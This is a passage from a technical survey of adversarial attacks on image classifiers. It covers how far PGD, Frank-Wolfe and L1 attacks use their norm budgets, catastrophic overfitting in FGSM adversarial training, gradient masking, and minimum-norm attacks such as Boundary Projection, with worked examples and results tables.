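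The gap shows that gradient signs change more along the attack's path in standard models, which fits the stronger curvature other researchers have measured in them. It does not show that a standard model's loss is highest away from the vertices. In Frank-Wolfe, a coordinate whose gradient has the wrong sign for the first ten steps and the right sign for the last ten ends at 0.48ε, because the average still includes the early steps. PGD with steps of ε/4 could move the same coordinate from −ε to ε in eight steps. On the same loss, PGD could therefore end at a vertex while Frank-Wolfe stops well short of it.

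A high ratio is also ambiguous, because the early steps count for so little. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts point out that a ratio of exactly 1 means the signs never changed, so the whole attack was equivalent to FGSM. But an attack with a ratio slightly below 1 can still differ greatly from FGSM. If the first sign vector differs from all the later ones in half the coordinates, and the later ones agree with each other, the ratio is still 0.995, although FGSM would have moved those coordinates the wrong way.

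The same example contradicts their second theorem, which is meant to show that a highly distorted attack stays close to its first step. According to the theorem, if the squared distortion ratio is at least 1 − η, the L2 distance between the first and last perturbations, divided by ε√d, is at most √((K − 1)η). In the example this bound is 0.42, but the distance is 1.41. The bound is correct if every step has the same weight. With the usual increasing weights, K − 1 must be replaced with K(K + 1)/2 − 1, which for 20 steps is 209 instead of 19.

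The signs of the robust models' gradients are probably stable from the start, since FGSM was nearly as strong as multi-step attacks on robust models in separate experiments. But the distortion ratio of a 20-step attack mainly reflects the later gradients. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also measured distortion during catastrophic overfitting, using two-step attacks in which the first gradient has a third of the weight.

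They warn against reading PGD's distortion in the same way, because a large step size can push it to the maximum on any loss. If the step is 2ε or more, every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves to a limit of its allowed range from any starting point. The distortion ratio is then 1 even if all the signs flip at every step. Frank-Wolfe's average retains information about past signs that PGD loses when it clips. With smaller steps, PGD's distortion must be compared with the random-sign baseline.

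### How much of an L1 budget attacks use

Shirian and colleagues (October 2026) precisely measured the norm of L1 perturbations as a check in a study of whether L1 attacks need to make large changes to a few coordinates. They capped the change to any single coordinate, kept the L1 budget, and measured how many attacks still succeeded. They used APGD-L1 (the L1 version of Auto-PGD), SLIDE (which follows only the steepest 1% of coordinates at each step), and a minimum-norm attack.

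A capped attack might look less concentrated only because it uses less of the budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues measured the L1 norm of each successful capped perturbation and used it as the budget for the ordinary uncapped attack on the same image. The L1 norms of the uncapped perturbations matched these budgets with a median relative error below one part in a million, and in each of the four experiments 95% of the errors were below one part in 100,000. On these standard networks, APGD-L1 and SLIDE therefore end on the L1 boundary, with a norm ratio of 1 for practical purposes.

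The table compares medians for the paired perturbations. Effective support is ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals n if n coordinates of δ have the same nonzero magnitude and the rest are zero. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Network and attack | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 | 37 | 90 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
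| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 38 | 55 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, APGD-L1 | 215 | 1,770 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, SLIDE | 502 | 981 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Even the uncapped perturbations are far from a vertex of the L1 ball, where one coordinate uses the whole budget. Pixel limits explain part of this. If the loss were linear, the attacker would change the coordinate with the steepest gradient as far as its pixel allows, then the next steepest, and so on. The budget of 4 used for the CIFAR-10 rows would then cover about eight coordinates if each could change by 0.5, but the measured support is 37.

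Some of the remaining spread comes from the algorithm. Each SLIDE step changes one percent of a CIFAR-10 image's coordinates, or about 31, so SLIDE's support of 38 is close to that of a single step. The curvature of the loss could also contribute, but the two effects cannot be separated in this experiment.

The paired perturbations have the same L1 norm and nearly always both succeed. On ImageNet, the uncapped APGD-L1 attack fooled the network on 97% of the images where the capped one had succeeded, and its perturbations had an effective support about eight times smaller. Two perturbations of the same image can thus have a norm ratio of 1 and otherwise be very different.

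Across all 18 combinations of standard model and attack, a cap of 32/255 or less kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's successes. However, the cap has to be applied while the attack is running. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished APGD-L1 perturbations at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, 47% still succeeded, compared with 92% when the cap was applied at every step. Clipping a finished perturbation leaves part of the budget unused, because the attack has ended and can't use it elsewhere.

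A cap of 32/255 raised APGD-L1's success rate against ViT-B/16, a vision transformer for ImageNet, from 63.5% of images to 78.75%. Every capped perturbation was also available to the uncapped attack, so the uncapped attack must have missed many successful ones. On ResNet-50, extra attempts narrowed a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2, so weak optimisation caused part of it.

Attacks on robust models could be spread less before losing successes. At the main budgets, the median cap that kept 95% of the successes was 64/255, compared with 8/255 for standard models. On two robust XCiT transformers trained against L∞ attacks, APGD-L1 lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap. This would be expected if the loss of a robust model is closer to linear, since a cap then forces the attacker to use the budget on less steep coordinates. The evidence is thin, though. SLIDE kept 95% of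 its successes under a cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet XCiT, and attacks on the robust models rarely succeeded in the first place. For example, APGD-L1 fooled a model trained for L1 robustness on only 8.65% of images. Shirian and colleagues did not repeat the matched-norm check on robust models.

### Frank-Wolfe under L1

Korotkova and Katrutsa compared PGD with Frank-Wolfe attacks under L1 on logistic regression for MNIST, and on a ResNet-56 and a vision transformer for CIFAR-10. They recorded accuracy, running time and the number of non-zero coordinates in the perturbation, but not its final norm.

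Under an L1 constraint, each Frank-Wolfe step adds weight to a point whose only nonzero coordinate is +ε or −ε. An average of such points has an L1 norm of exactly ε, unless the same coordinate receives both signs and they partly cancel. Apart from pixel limits, the attack therefore stays on the norm boundary even if the steepest coordinate changes at every step. A norm ratio of 1 is thus almost automatic and gives very little information about the loss.

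The number of non-zero coordinates is more informative. On ResNet-56, ten Frank-Wolfe steps changed only 2.8 coordinates on average, so the same few coordinates must have stayed the steepest for most of the attack. On logistic regression, three steps changed an average of 1.01. Stable gradients are unsurprising with such small budgets. The largest on CIFAR-10 was 64/255 for the whole image, about a sixteenth of the budget of 4 that Shirian and colleagues used.

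PGD, by contrast, changed an average of 2,957 of the 3,072 coordinates after ten steps on the same ResNet-56. At the largest budget, it reduced accuracy from 94.37% to only 94.19%, while Frank-Wolfe reduced it to 92.08%. Spreading the budget over so many coordinates could by itself explain the small drop. If PGD divided 64/255 evenly over the image, each coordinate would change by 0.00008, and under a linear loss the increase in loss would depend on the average slope instead of the steepest one. But PGD may also have failed to use the whole budget, as Godfrey and colleagues found with some standard step sizes. Distinguishing these explanations would require the perturbation's final norm.

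The transformer results are harder to use. The row for ten-step Frank-Wolfe repeats the ResNet-56 accuracies and pixel count exactly, which looks like a copying error. The conclusion that Frank-Wolfe was strongest on the transformer relies on that row. In the other rows, no L1 attack moved accuracy by more than 0.07 percentage points from its clean value of 97.28%.

### Norms between L1 and L2

Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested the widest range of networks in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked standard and adversarially trained versions of nine architectures, five convolutional and four transformer-based, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of flower photographs and a set of German traffic signs. They varied the norm parameter p from 1 to 2, using APGD-L1 at p = 1 and a Frank-Wolfe attack for every p above 1.

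If the loss is linear, the best perturbation under these norms has coordinates with magnitudes proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)) and the same signs as the gradient g. A coordinate whose slope is half the steepest therefore changes by half as much as the steepest one at p = 2, a quarter as much at p = 1.5, and about a thousandth as much at p = 1.1. Perturbations should become steadily sparser as p falls towards 1.

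Duhme and colleagues found that sparsity generally rose as p fell from 2, but peaked near p = 1.3. For adversarially trained models, this peak was the highest sparsity in the range, and attacks with p near 1 changed almost the whole image. The paper attributes the peak mainly to the switch of algorithm at p = 1, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same Frank-Wolfe attack ran at both 1.3 and 1.01. Pixel limits probably matter too, because once an attack has pushed the pixels with the largest gradients to their limits, it has to use the rest of its budget on others. Averaging over steps in which different pixels have the largest gradients would also spread the perturbation.

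Duhme and colleagues did not record the final norm of the perturbations, which would have been informative because a Frank-Wolfe attack whose gradients change direction tends to leave some of the budget unused for any p strictly between 1 and infinity, as it does under L2. Any such shortfall would not show in their results, because they chose ε separately for each network, dataset and norm so that the attack cut accuracy to a third of its clean value. If an attack used only 80% of its budget, they would have arrived at a larger ε.

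### Solvers without projection

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, came close to the test that would best separate the effect of the loss from that of the algorithm. They solved the same fixed-budget problems with Auto-PGD and with PWCF, a general solver for constrained optimisation that does not project onto the ball. If both methods produced perturbations on the norm boundary, projection could not be the only cause. They used L1, L2 and L∞ budgets on 500 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and a standard model that every attack fooled.

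Their measure was ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂, which is larger for denser perturbations. It varied more between images with PWCF than with Auto-PGD, and it depended on whether the attack maximised cross-entropy or the margin between logits. But halving the whole perturbation doesn't change the ratio, which is √d both at a vertex of the L∞ ball and halfway from the centre to that vertex. The ratio therefore can't show whether a perturbation reaches the boundary of the norm ball, and neither can effective support or the sparsity measures of Duhme and colleagues, for the same reason.

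Liang and colleagues attribute the variety in solvers' solutions to the size of the budget. If success is all that matters and ε is well above the robust radius, whole regions of the ball contain equally good perturbations, and each solver finds a different one. For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, they estimated the robust radius for 88 images and found that the standard budget of 12 is usually much larger. This argument is strongest for a loss that only records whether the prediction is wrong. Untargeted cross-entropy keeps rising after the prediction has changed, so it distinguishes between successful perturbations and can still push a solver toward the boundary.

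### What has been measured

The table lists the measurements and the most obvious gap next to each. All of them come from image classifiers.

| Norm and attack | Networks and data | What the researchers recorded | Apparently untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, PGD to convergence (Moon and colleagues) | robust wide ResNet, CIFAR-10; a remark on ImageNet | distribution of coordinate values | the same plot for a standard model or a transformer |
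| L∞, Frank-Wolfe, 20 steps (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts) | three architectures, standard and robust, CIFAR-10 | L∞ norm and distortion ratio | larger images and other budgets |
| L∞, PGD, 20 steps (Durgule) | small standard and robust networks, Fashion-MNIST | loss, gradient cosine and step of first success | the norm along the path |
| L1, APGD-L1 and SLIDE (Shirian and colleagues) | standard ResNets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | final norm against assigned budget; effective support | final norm on robust models |
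| L1, PGD and Frank-Wolfe (Korotkova and Katrutsa) | logistic regression, MNIST; ResNet-56 and a transformer, CIFAR-10 | accuracy and non-zero coordinates | final norm of the PGD attacks |
| p from 1 to 2, mostly Frank-Wolfe (Duhme and colleagues) | nine architectures, standard and robust, four datasets | sparsity and smoothness | final norm at any p |
| L1, L2 and L∞, Auto-PGD and PWCF (Liang and colleagues) | standard model, ImageNet-100 | sparsity | final norm without projection |

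L2 is the largest gap, since none of these studies reports a final L2 norm for an L2 attack. The formula from the Frank-Wolfe theorem suggests a cheap way to fill it. Under L2, every point that the attack aims at has length ε, so the same calculation, with β for the angle between two gradients, gives the norm ratio itself:

‖δ‖₂ / ε = √(1 − 2 Σ_{l<j} αₗαⱼ(1 − cos βₗⱼ)).

After 20 steps of a Frank-Wolfe attack on the usual schedule, the ratio of the perturbation's L2 norm to ε is 1 if the gradient's direction never changes, 0.73 if every pair of gradients has a cosine of 0.5, and 0.26 if all the gradients are at right angles. PGD with steps of ε/4 would end on the sphere in all three cases. Running both attacks on the same standard and robust networks would show how much of PGD's norm ratio is due to projection and how much to stable gradients.

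## Models for which the worst perturbation lies inside the ball

### Catastrophic overfitting

Longer perturbations usually do more damage, but adversarial training can produce networks for which this is not true. In FGSM training, every training perturbation is a full-length step along the gradient signs. The network can lower its training loss by learning to classify inputs correctly after the full step, even if it misclassifies them after a shorter step in the same direction.

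Adversarial training with FGSM often ends in catastrophic overfitting. Partway through, accuracy under multi-step attacks such as PGD drops to nearly zero, often within a single epoch, while accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises. After this drop, a short step in the FGSM direction can change the network's prediction even though the full step δ does not, so the loss peaks somewhere between x and x + δ.

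A two-pixel loss can behave in the same way. Let ε = 1 and let the change in the loss be

1.2δ₁ + 0.8δ₂ − 1.25(δ₁ + δ₂)² + 0.75(δ₁ − δ₂)².

The gradient at the clean image is (1.2, 0.8), so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the loss is 3 lower than at the start. On that path, the loss peaks a fifth of the way there, at (0.2, 0.2), where it is 0.2 higher than at the start, which would be impossible if the loss were convex.

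### The loss along the FGSM direction

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and ε = 8/255. The network collapsed at about epoch 13. They then scaled the FGSM perturbation of each test image to different lengths and measured accuracy. At epochs 12 and 13, accuracy fell as the perturbation grew. At epochs 14 and 15, it was lowest at about 20% of the full length, or 1.6/255, and rose again beyond that. For the rest of training, perturbations at 20% of the full length always reduced accuracy more than those at 60% or 100%.

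Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, had called the same shape a distorted interval. They took images that the network classifies correctly both when clean and after a full FGSM step, and tested 100 points along the line between the two. They call the share of these images misclassified at one or more points "distortion", which is unrelated to the distortion ratio. Distortion rises when a network collapses. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at zero for networks trained with two-step PGD. For single-step training from a random start, it rose in the 22nd of 200 epochs, just as accuracy under seven-step PGD fell. The network recovered between epochs 45 and 72, then collapsed permanently.

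Over three runs, the collapsed networks classified 84.5% of clean test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 0.1% under 50-step PGD but rose to 95.1% under FGSM. When Kim and colleagues applied FGSM only to images the networks already classified correctly, accuracy on the full test set was 84.4%, so the attack caused almost no new errors. The gain of about 11 percentage points came from images the networks had misclassified, and FGSM corrected about two-thirds of these.

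This may happen because the attacker computes the gradient using the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label into the image. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a related idea by comparing the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in the training data that makes a network output a particular class. It reports that collapsed networks respond to universal patterns that distinguish the classes.

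The interior peak also appears in other experiments. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), the average loss rises steadily with the length of the FGSM step for a PGD-trained network, but not for an FGSM-trained one. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divides CIFAR-10 into subsets by the size of the images' gradients. As the step size used in training grows, the subsets with large gradients collapse first, and the loss is then highest in the middle of the budget.

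The loss may have more than one peak along the line. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many lengths, including negative steps, which go against the gradient signs. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255 and −2/255.

### Whether the peak is the worst point in the ball

All of these tests follow a single line through the ball. A peak on that line shows that some interior points have a higher loss than the FGSM vertex, but another vertex could have a higher loss still. In the two-pixel example, the worst point in the square is the vertex (1, −1), where the loss is 3.4 higher than at the clean image. The peak at (0.2, 0.2) is not a local maximum over the square, because the gradient there is (0.2, −0.2), and an attacker can raise the loss by moving perpendicular to the FGSM direction.

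Kim and colleagues also measured the average absolute value of the coordinates in seven-step PGD perturbations and found that it fell during the collapse. They infer that a perturbation smaller than the maximum is enough to fool the network. The 100-point test supports this directly, but the PGD measurement is ambiguous. Their steps were ε/4 long, and if the gradient signs changed at random, steps of that length would bring the average down to about 0.56ε in the long run while the L∞ norm stayed at ε. The fall could therefore reflect unstable signs rather than a perturbation inside the ball. Showing that the worst perturbation is inside the ball would require the final L∞ norm of strong attacks on collapsed networks, and evidence that no point on the boundary has a higher loss.

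### Length, direction and variety

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed length of the training steps. They instead test a few evenly spaced points along each step and train on the misclassified point nearest the original image, or on the full step if there is none. With three test points, their CIFAR-10 networks kept 33.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD after 3.9 hours of training. Two-step PGD training reached 36.0% in 4.5 hours, and seven-step training reached 40.5% in 11.1 hours. As a control, they gave every image the average step length their method had chosen in that epoch. The network still collapsed, so the step length has to be chosen separately for each image.

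Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli resumed their run from epoch 12 and tested the network batch by batch as it collapsed. Their measurements suggest that the direction fails first, at least in plain FGSM training.

| Batches since epoch 12 | Accuracy under ten-step PGD | Effect of steps in the FGSM direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0–140 | network still robust | longer steps do more damage |
| 140–392 | falls to zero | steps of every length lose their effect |
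| 392–784 | stays at zero | steps of 20% length become the most damaging |

In this run the interior peak appeared only after robustness was lost, so it cannot have caused the loss. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found a similar order in three FGSM runs on CIFAR-10. The cosine between the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches, and accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed only after that.

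A network's robustness can also collapse without the loss peaking inside the ball. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network with a single step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves just past it. Accuracy under PGD began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, but longer perturbations remained more damaging throughout. Robustness collapsed because the DeepFool steps used in training had become too short to have any effect.

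Placing every training perturbation at a vertex seems to make the collapse more likely. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that FGSM training from a random start in the ball can produce robust networks, but that a step of 2ε, which moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient to ±ε, causes the collapse. With a step of 1.25ε, only about 62% of the coordinates would reach ±ε, so the training perturbations are more varied as well as shorter.

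In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) argue that a random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbation, and that the randomness itself is unimportant. An experiment by Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who left out the projection so that perturbations could extend beyond the ball, counts against this. The table compares the largest ε at which each version avoided collapse with the typical size (root mean square) of a perturbation coordinate. The sizes are calculated for gradient signs that are independent of the starting point, ignoring pixel limits.

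| Training step of length ε on CIFAR-10 | Typical coordinate | Largest ε without collapse |
|---|---|---|
| from the clean image | ε | 5/255 |
| from a random start, with projection | 0.82ε | 8/255 |
| from a random start, without projection | 1.15ε | 11/255 |

The longest perturbations were the safest, so variety must matter too, though how much seems to depend on the setting. Teymourian and colleagues train with steps whose length adapts to the curvature of the loss and varies at random between coordinates. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, their network kept 45.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Accuracy was 45.4% without the random variation and 17.2% without the adaptive length.

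The choice of norm may also matter. Mehouachi and Jabari found that a wide ResNet collapsed under L∞ training with ε = 8/255 but not under L2 training with ε = 32/255. They attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates, because FGSM uses only the gradient's signs and so perturbs every coordinate by the full ε. However, the L2 perturbations were also about 14 times shorter, since 32/255 is about 0.13 and a vertex of the L∞ ball is at an L2 distance of 1.74 from its center.

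The same problem affects their tests of norms between L2 and L∞ with ε held at 8/255. The best results on CIFAR-10 came with p between about 16 and 32. At p = 16, a perturbation has at most 61% of a vertex's L2 length. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli avoided the collapse just by shortening the FGSM step to 5/255, which gives 62% of that vertex's length. Separating the effect of the norm from the effect of length would require perturbations of equal L2 length.

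Once a network has collapsed, minimizing the training loss does little to restore its robustness. Pan moved a network's weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along the way, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 69–77% of its initial value. Pan therefore resets the weights to the average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best. On CIFAR-10, one training method collapsed in two of four runs without resets and in none of four runs with them.

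### Distortion as a warning sign

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at ε = 8/255 and tracked the distortion ratio of ten-step Frank-Wolfe attacks on validation images. When accuracy under PGD dropped, the ratio dropped too. The ratio stayed high throughout training in a network trained on ten-step Frank-Wolfe attacks.

Two steps are enough to see the change. The second gradient comes from the FGSM endpoint and has a weight of 2/3. If a share q of the signs flip between the two gradients, the formula for Frank-Wolfe attacks gives a distortion ratio of

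√(1 − 8q/9).

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report that more than 30% of the signs flip in collapsed networks, compared with as few as 10% in more robust ones. The corresponding ratios are at most 0.86 and about 0.95, while random signs would give 0.75. On 1,000 validation images, the ratios were high at epoch 15, when the network was most robust, and began to fall around epoch 23. The two-step attack fooled the network on only 16% of images, so its success rate would have been little help in detecting the collapse.

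A low ratio shows that the gradient changes a great deal between the clean image and the FGSM endpoint, but not where the loss is highest. The loss is falling at the endpoint only if the slopes that have changed sign are larger in total than those that have not, and a count of sign changes does not measure the size of the slopes.

Teymourian and colleagues propose a similar measure, PertAlign, that accounts for the size of the slopes. It is the cosine between the gradient used to make the training perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. Training already computes nearly all of the second gradient when it updates the weights, so the measure adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Pan's cosine gave an earlier warning, but it requires a PGD attack.

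The same two gradients give an estimate of where the loss peaks. Let g be the gradient at the start of a step of length α, p its signs, and g′ the gradient at the end. The slope of the loss along the step is ‖g‖₁ at the start and p·g′ at the end. If it changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

In the two-pixel example, the slope goes from 2 to −8 over a step of length 1, so the loss peaks at a step of length 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, as before. If the slope does not fall, the loss is highest at the longest step allowed.

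For training, Teymourian and colleagues replace α in the numerator with a constant, average the slope ratio over earlier batches and allow steps of up to 2ε. These changes make α* a rough guide to curvature rather than an estimate of each image's peak. α* stayed at its maximum after the first few batches on CIFAR-10 but kept changing on PathMNIST. Their PathMNIST network kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that includes Auto-PGD, compared with 0.4% for an FGSM-trained network.

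*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the training attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few appear before the collapse, so individual training images can also provide a warning. Training on these examples makes their effect grow rapidly. If an FGSM step from the clean image lowers the loss, the loss must have peaked inside the ball along that line. The step follows the gradient signs, so the loss rises at first and can end below its starting value only if it peaks in between.

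### Adapting the number of attack steps

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use the two-step distortion ratio to decide how strong the training attack should be. In the first few batches of each epoch, the program trains on two-step attacks and averages their distortion ratios. If the average is above a threshold r, the program halves the number of steps used in the previous epoch, down to a minimum of one. If it is below r, the program adds two steps to that number, up to a set maximum. It uses the new number for the rest of the epoch. With r = 0.9, for example, an average of 0.93 would reduce four steps to two, and an average of 0.85 in the next epoch would restore the four.

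They started from a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and trained it for another 30 epochs with each method at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 78.4% | 36.0% | 11.1 |
| FGSM with the search of Kim and colleagues | 84.0% | 39.7% | 13.9 |
| Adaptive Frank-Wolfe, r = 0.865 | 83.3% | 41.8% | 11.5 |
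| PGD, 2 steps | 83.4% | 44.1% | 15.3 |
| Adaptive Frank-Wolfe, r = 0.900 | 82.3% | 45.1% | 16.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 82.3% | 45.4% | 49.8 |

The adaptive method comes close to ten-step PGD training in a third of the time and clearly beats the single-step methods. Its advantage over ordinary two-step PGD is much smaller, and on CIFAR-100 at the same ε, two-step PGD was slightly ahead, with 22.0% accuracy under AutoAttack against 21.6% for the adaptive method. Both took about 15 minutes to train. Most of the benefit at this budget may therefore come simply from using a second gradient.

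### Gradient masking

An attack can also end inside the ball because of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the network's gradients don't help the attack find them. For instance, if rounding reduces a tiny gradient to exactly zero, its sign is also zero and PGD does not move.

Gradients that keep reversing can have the same effect. In the two-pixel example, PGD with steps of 0.25 moves from the clean image at (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.25), where both slopes are negative, and then back. It repeats this forever, so its norm ratio never exceeds 0.25, although the worst perturbation is at a vertex. In a real image, at least one coordinate would almost certainly reach its cap, so reversing gradients are more likely to produce a low saturated share than a low norm ratio.

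A line search helps distinguish an attack that got stuck from one that found a real maximum. The attacker computes the loss at many lengths along a chosen direction, without using gradients. If the loss is higher further out, the attack stopped too early. In the example, the search finds the peak at (0.2, 0.2), and PGD started from there reaches the vertex (1, −1) in five steps. A random restart can also work. PGD started from (0.3, −0.2) reaches the same vertex in four steps.

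If the worst perturbation lies inside the ball, the loss falls in every direction from it, and no restart would reach a higher loss. A tiny gradient isn't sufficient evidence of such a maximum, because gradient masking can also produce one. Many restarts that reach no higher loss make it more plausible that a maximum is the highest in the ball, but they cannot prove it.

Pan observed gradient masking as FGSM-trained networks collapsed. Accuracy under three-step PGD with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network. Pan suggests that the network becomes so confident that the loss is almost flat around the image, which stalls short attacks. This explanation is probably incomplete, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does not shorten its steps. Kim and colleagues found that the average squared gradient norm rose to about 35 times its earlier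 level during the collapse, though a few images with very large gradients could dominate that average. Misleading gradient signs would explain why short attacks fail even if the loss is not flat.

Testing only full-length FGSM steps would have put the robust accuracy of Kim and colleagues' networks at 95.1%, when the true figure was close to zero. Testing shorter steps would reveal a distorted interval, but not every collapse. Between batches 140 and 392 of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, steps of every length along the FGSM direction were losing their effect while PGD broke the network. Perturbations made on a different network can also miss the collapse. Kim and colleagues' collapsed networks still had 80.8% accuracy against perturbations made on a separate network trained on clean images. Kim and colleagues exposed the collapse with 50-step PGD from ten random starts and with AutoAttack,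 which reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

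## Attacks that seek the smallest perturbation

### The distance to the decision boundary

An attack that ends on the norm boundary may have gone much further than it needed to. Let ρ(x) be the distance from the image x to the decision boundary, which is the same quantity as the local robust radius. An attacker who wants to find it has to solve the minimum-norm problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to a wrong prediction at x + δ,

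where x + δ must also have valid pixel values. If ρ(x) is less than ε, a fixed-budget attack that ends at length ε has raised the loss as far as it could, but it hasn't shown that the attacker needed a budget of ε.

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4) gives x a score of 1, and its prediction changes when the score falls below zero. The L2 distance from x to the decision boundary is 1/‖w‖₂ = 1/5 = 0.2, and the smallest perturbation that reaches it is (−0.12, −0.16). PGD with ε = 0.5 moves in the same direction, but the loss keeps rising after the prediction has changed, so the attack continues to (−0.3, −0.4), where the score is −1.5. The norm ratio is therefore 1, although 40% of the budget was enough to reach the decision boundary.

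The decision boundary is further away in any other direction. For a flat boundary, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* gives the distance as ρ(x) divided by the cosine of the angle to the shortest perturbation. Every direction within 66° of the shortest one reaches the boundary within a distance of ε = 0.5, so an attack can succeed without finding the best direction. A flat boundary would be about 55 times further away in a typical random direction from a CIFAR-10 image.

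### Where the sphere touches the decision boundary

If an L2 sphere around the image grows until it first touches the decision boundary, its radius is ρ(x), and the point of contact gives the smallest perturbation, δ. If the decision boundary is smooth at that point, it is tangent to the sphere, because a boundary that crossed the sphere at an angle would lie partly inside it, and a shorter perturbation would exist. The shared tangent plane is perpendicular to δ, so δ points along the normal of the decision boundary. This can fail at a corner of the boundary, or where limits on pixel values rule out the shortest perturbation.

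The contact also limits how the decision boundary can curve. Paiton and colleagues point out that the boundary can bend around the image only if its radius of curvature is larger than the distance to the image, because a tighter bend would cut into the sphere. The boundary can bulge towards the image with any curvature.

For a network with two classes, the fixed-budget and minimum-norm problems have the same solution when ε equals ρ(x), because the point of contact is the only place in the ball where the margin reaches zero. At larger budgets, and with more classes, the solutions can lie in very different directions. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 0, and classes B and C have logits of −1 + 5δ₁ and −3 + 10δ₂. The smallest perturbation is (0.2, 0), which reaches class B. With ε = 0.5, the highest cross-entropy in the ball is 2.17, very close to (0, 0.5), because the logit of C rises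 faster. The two perturbations are almost at right angles. (PGD started from the clean image would head for B and settle near (0.5, 0), where the loss is only 1.71.)

### Boundary Projection

*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduces Boundary Projection, an L2 attack that shortens a perturbation by moving along the decision boundary. The attack first takes steps of increasing size along the loss gradient until the prediction changes. From then on, it splits the perturbation into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to the gradient. The perpendicular part is tangent to the loss's level set, the set of inputs with the same loss as the current one, so shrinking this part shortens the perturbation and leaves the loss almost unchanged.

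At each step, the attack sets a target length s slightly below the perturbation's current length. It keeps the part of the perturbation along the gradient, which has length r, and shrinks the perpendicular part to length √(s² − r²), or to zero if r is greater than s. If a step makes the prediction correct again, the attack moves along the gradient until the perturbation is slightly longer than before.

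In the linear example, suppose the attack has reached (−0.4, 0), where the score is −0.2. The perturbation has length 0.4, with a component of length 0.24 along the gradient and a tangential component, at right angles to the gradient, of length 0.32. Reducing the total length to 0.32 shrinks the tangential component to 0.21 and moves the attack to (−0.31, −0.07), where the score is still −0.2. Further steps lead to (−0.144, −0.192), which has length 0.24 and no tangential component. The attack stops there, 20% beyond the true distance, because tangential steps never change a linear score. On a curved boundary, a tangential step can cross back to the correct side. The attack then moves along the gradient again, so it doesn't stay on one level set.

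Boundary Projection and PGD move in different tangent planes. Boundary Projection moves perpendicular to the gradient, which keeps the loss nearly constant while the perturbation shrinks, whereas PGD on the norm sphere moves perpendicular to the perturbation δ, which keeps its length nearly constant while the loss rises. At (−0.4, 0) the planes are lines that meet at 53°, the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. They coincide only when the perturbation is parallel to the gradient, as it is both at a maximum on the norm sphere and at the smallest perturbation.

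Zhang and colleagues compared the average L2 length of successful perturbations after 100 gradient computations. They ran PGD with several values of ε and kept the shortest successful perturbation for each image. DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm) is a minimum-norm attack that works like PGD on a sphere whose radius shrinks after a success and grows after a failure.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
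|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.74 | 0.60 | 1.85 |
| DDN | 1.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Boundary Projection | 1.37 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

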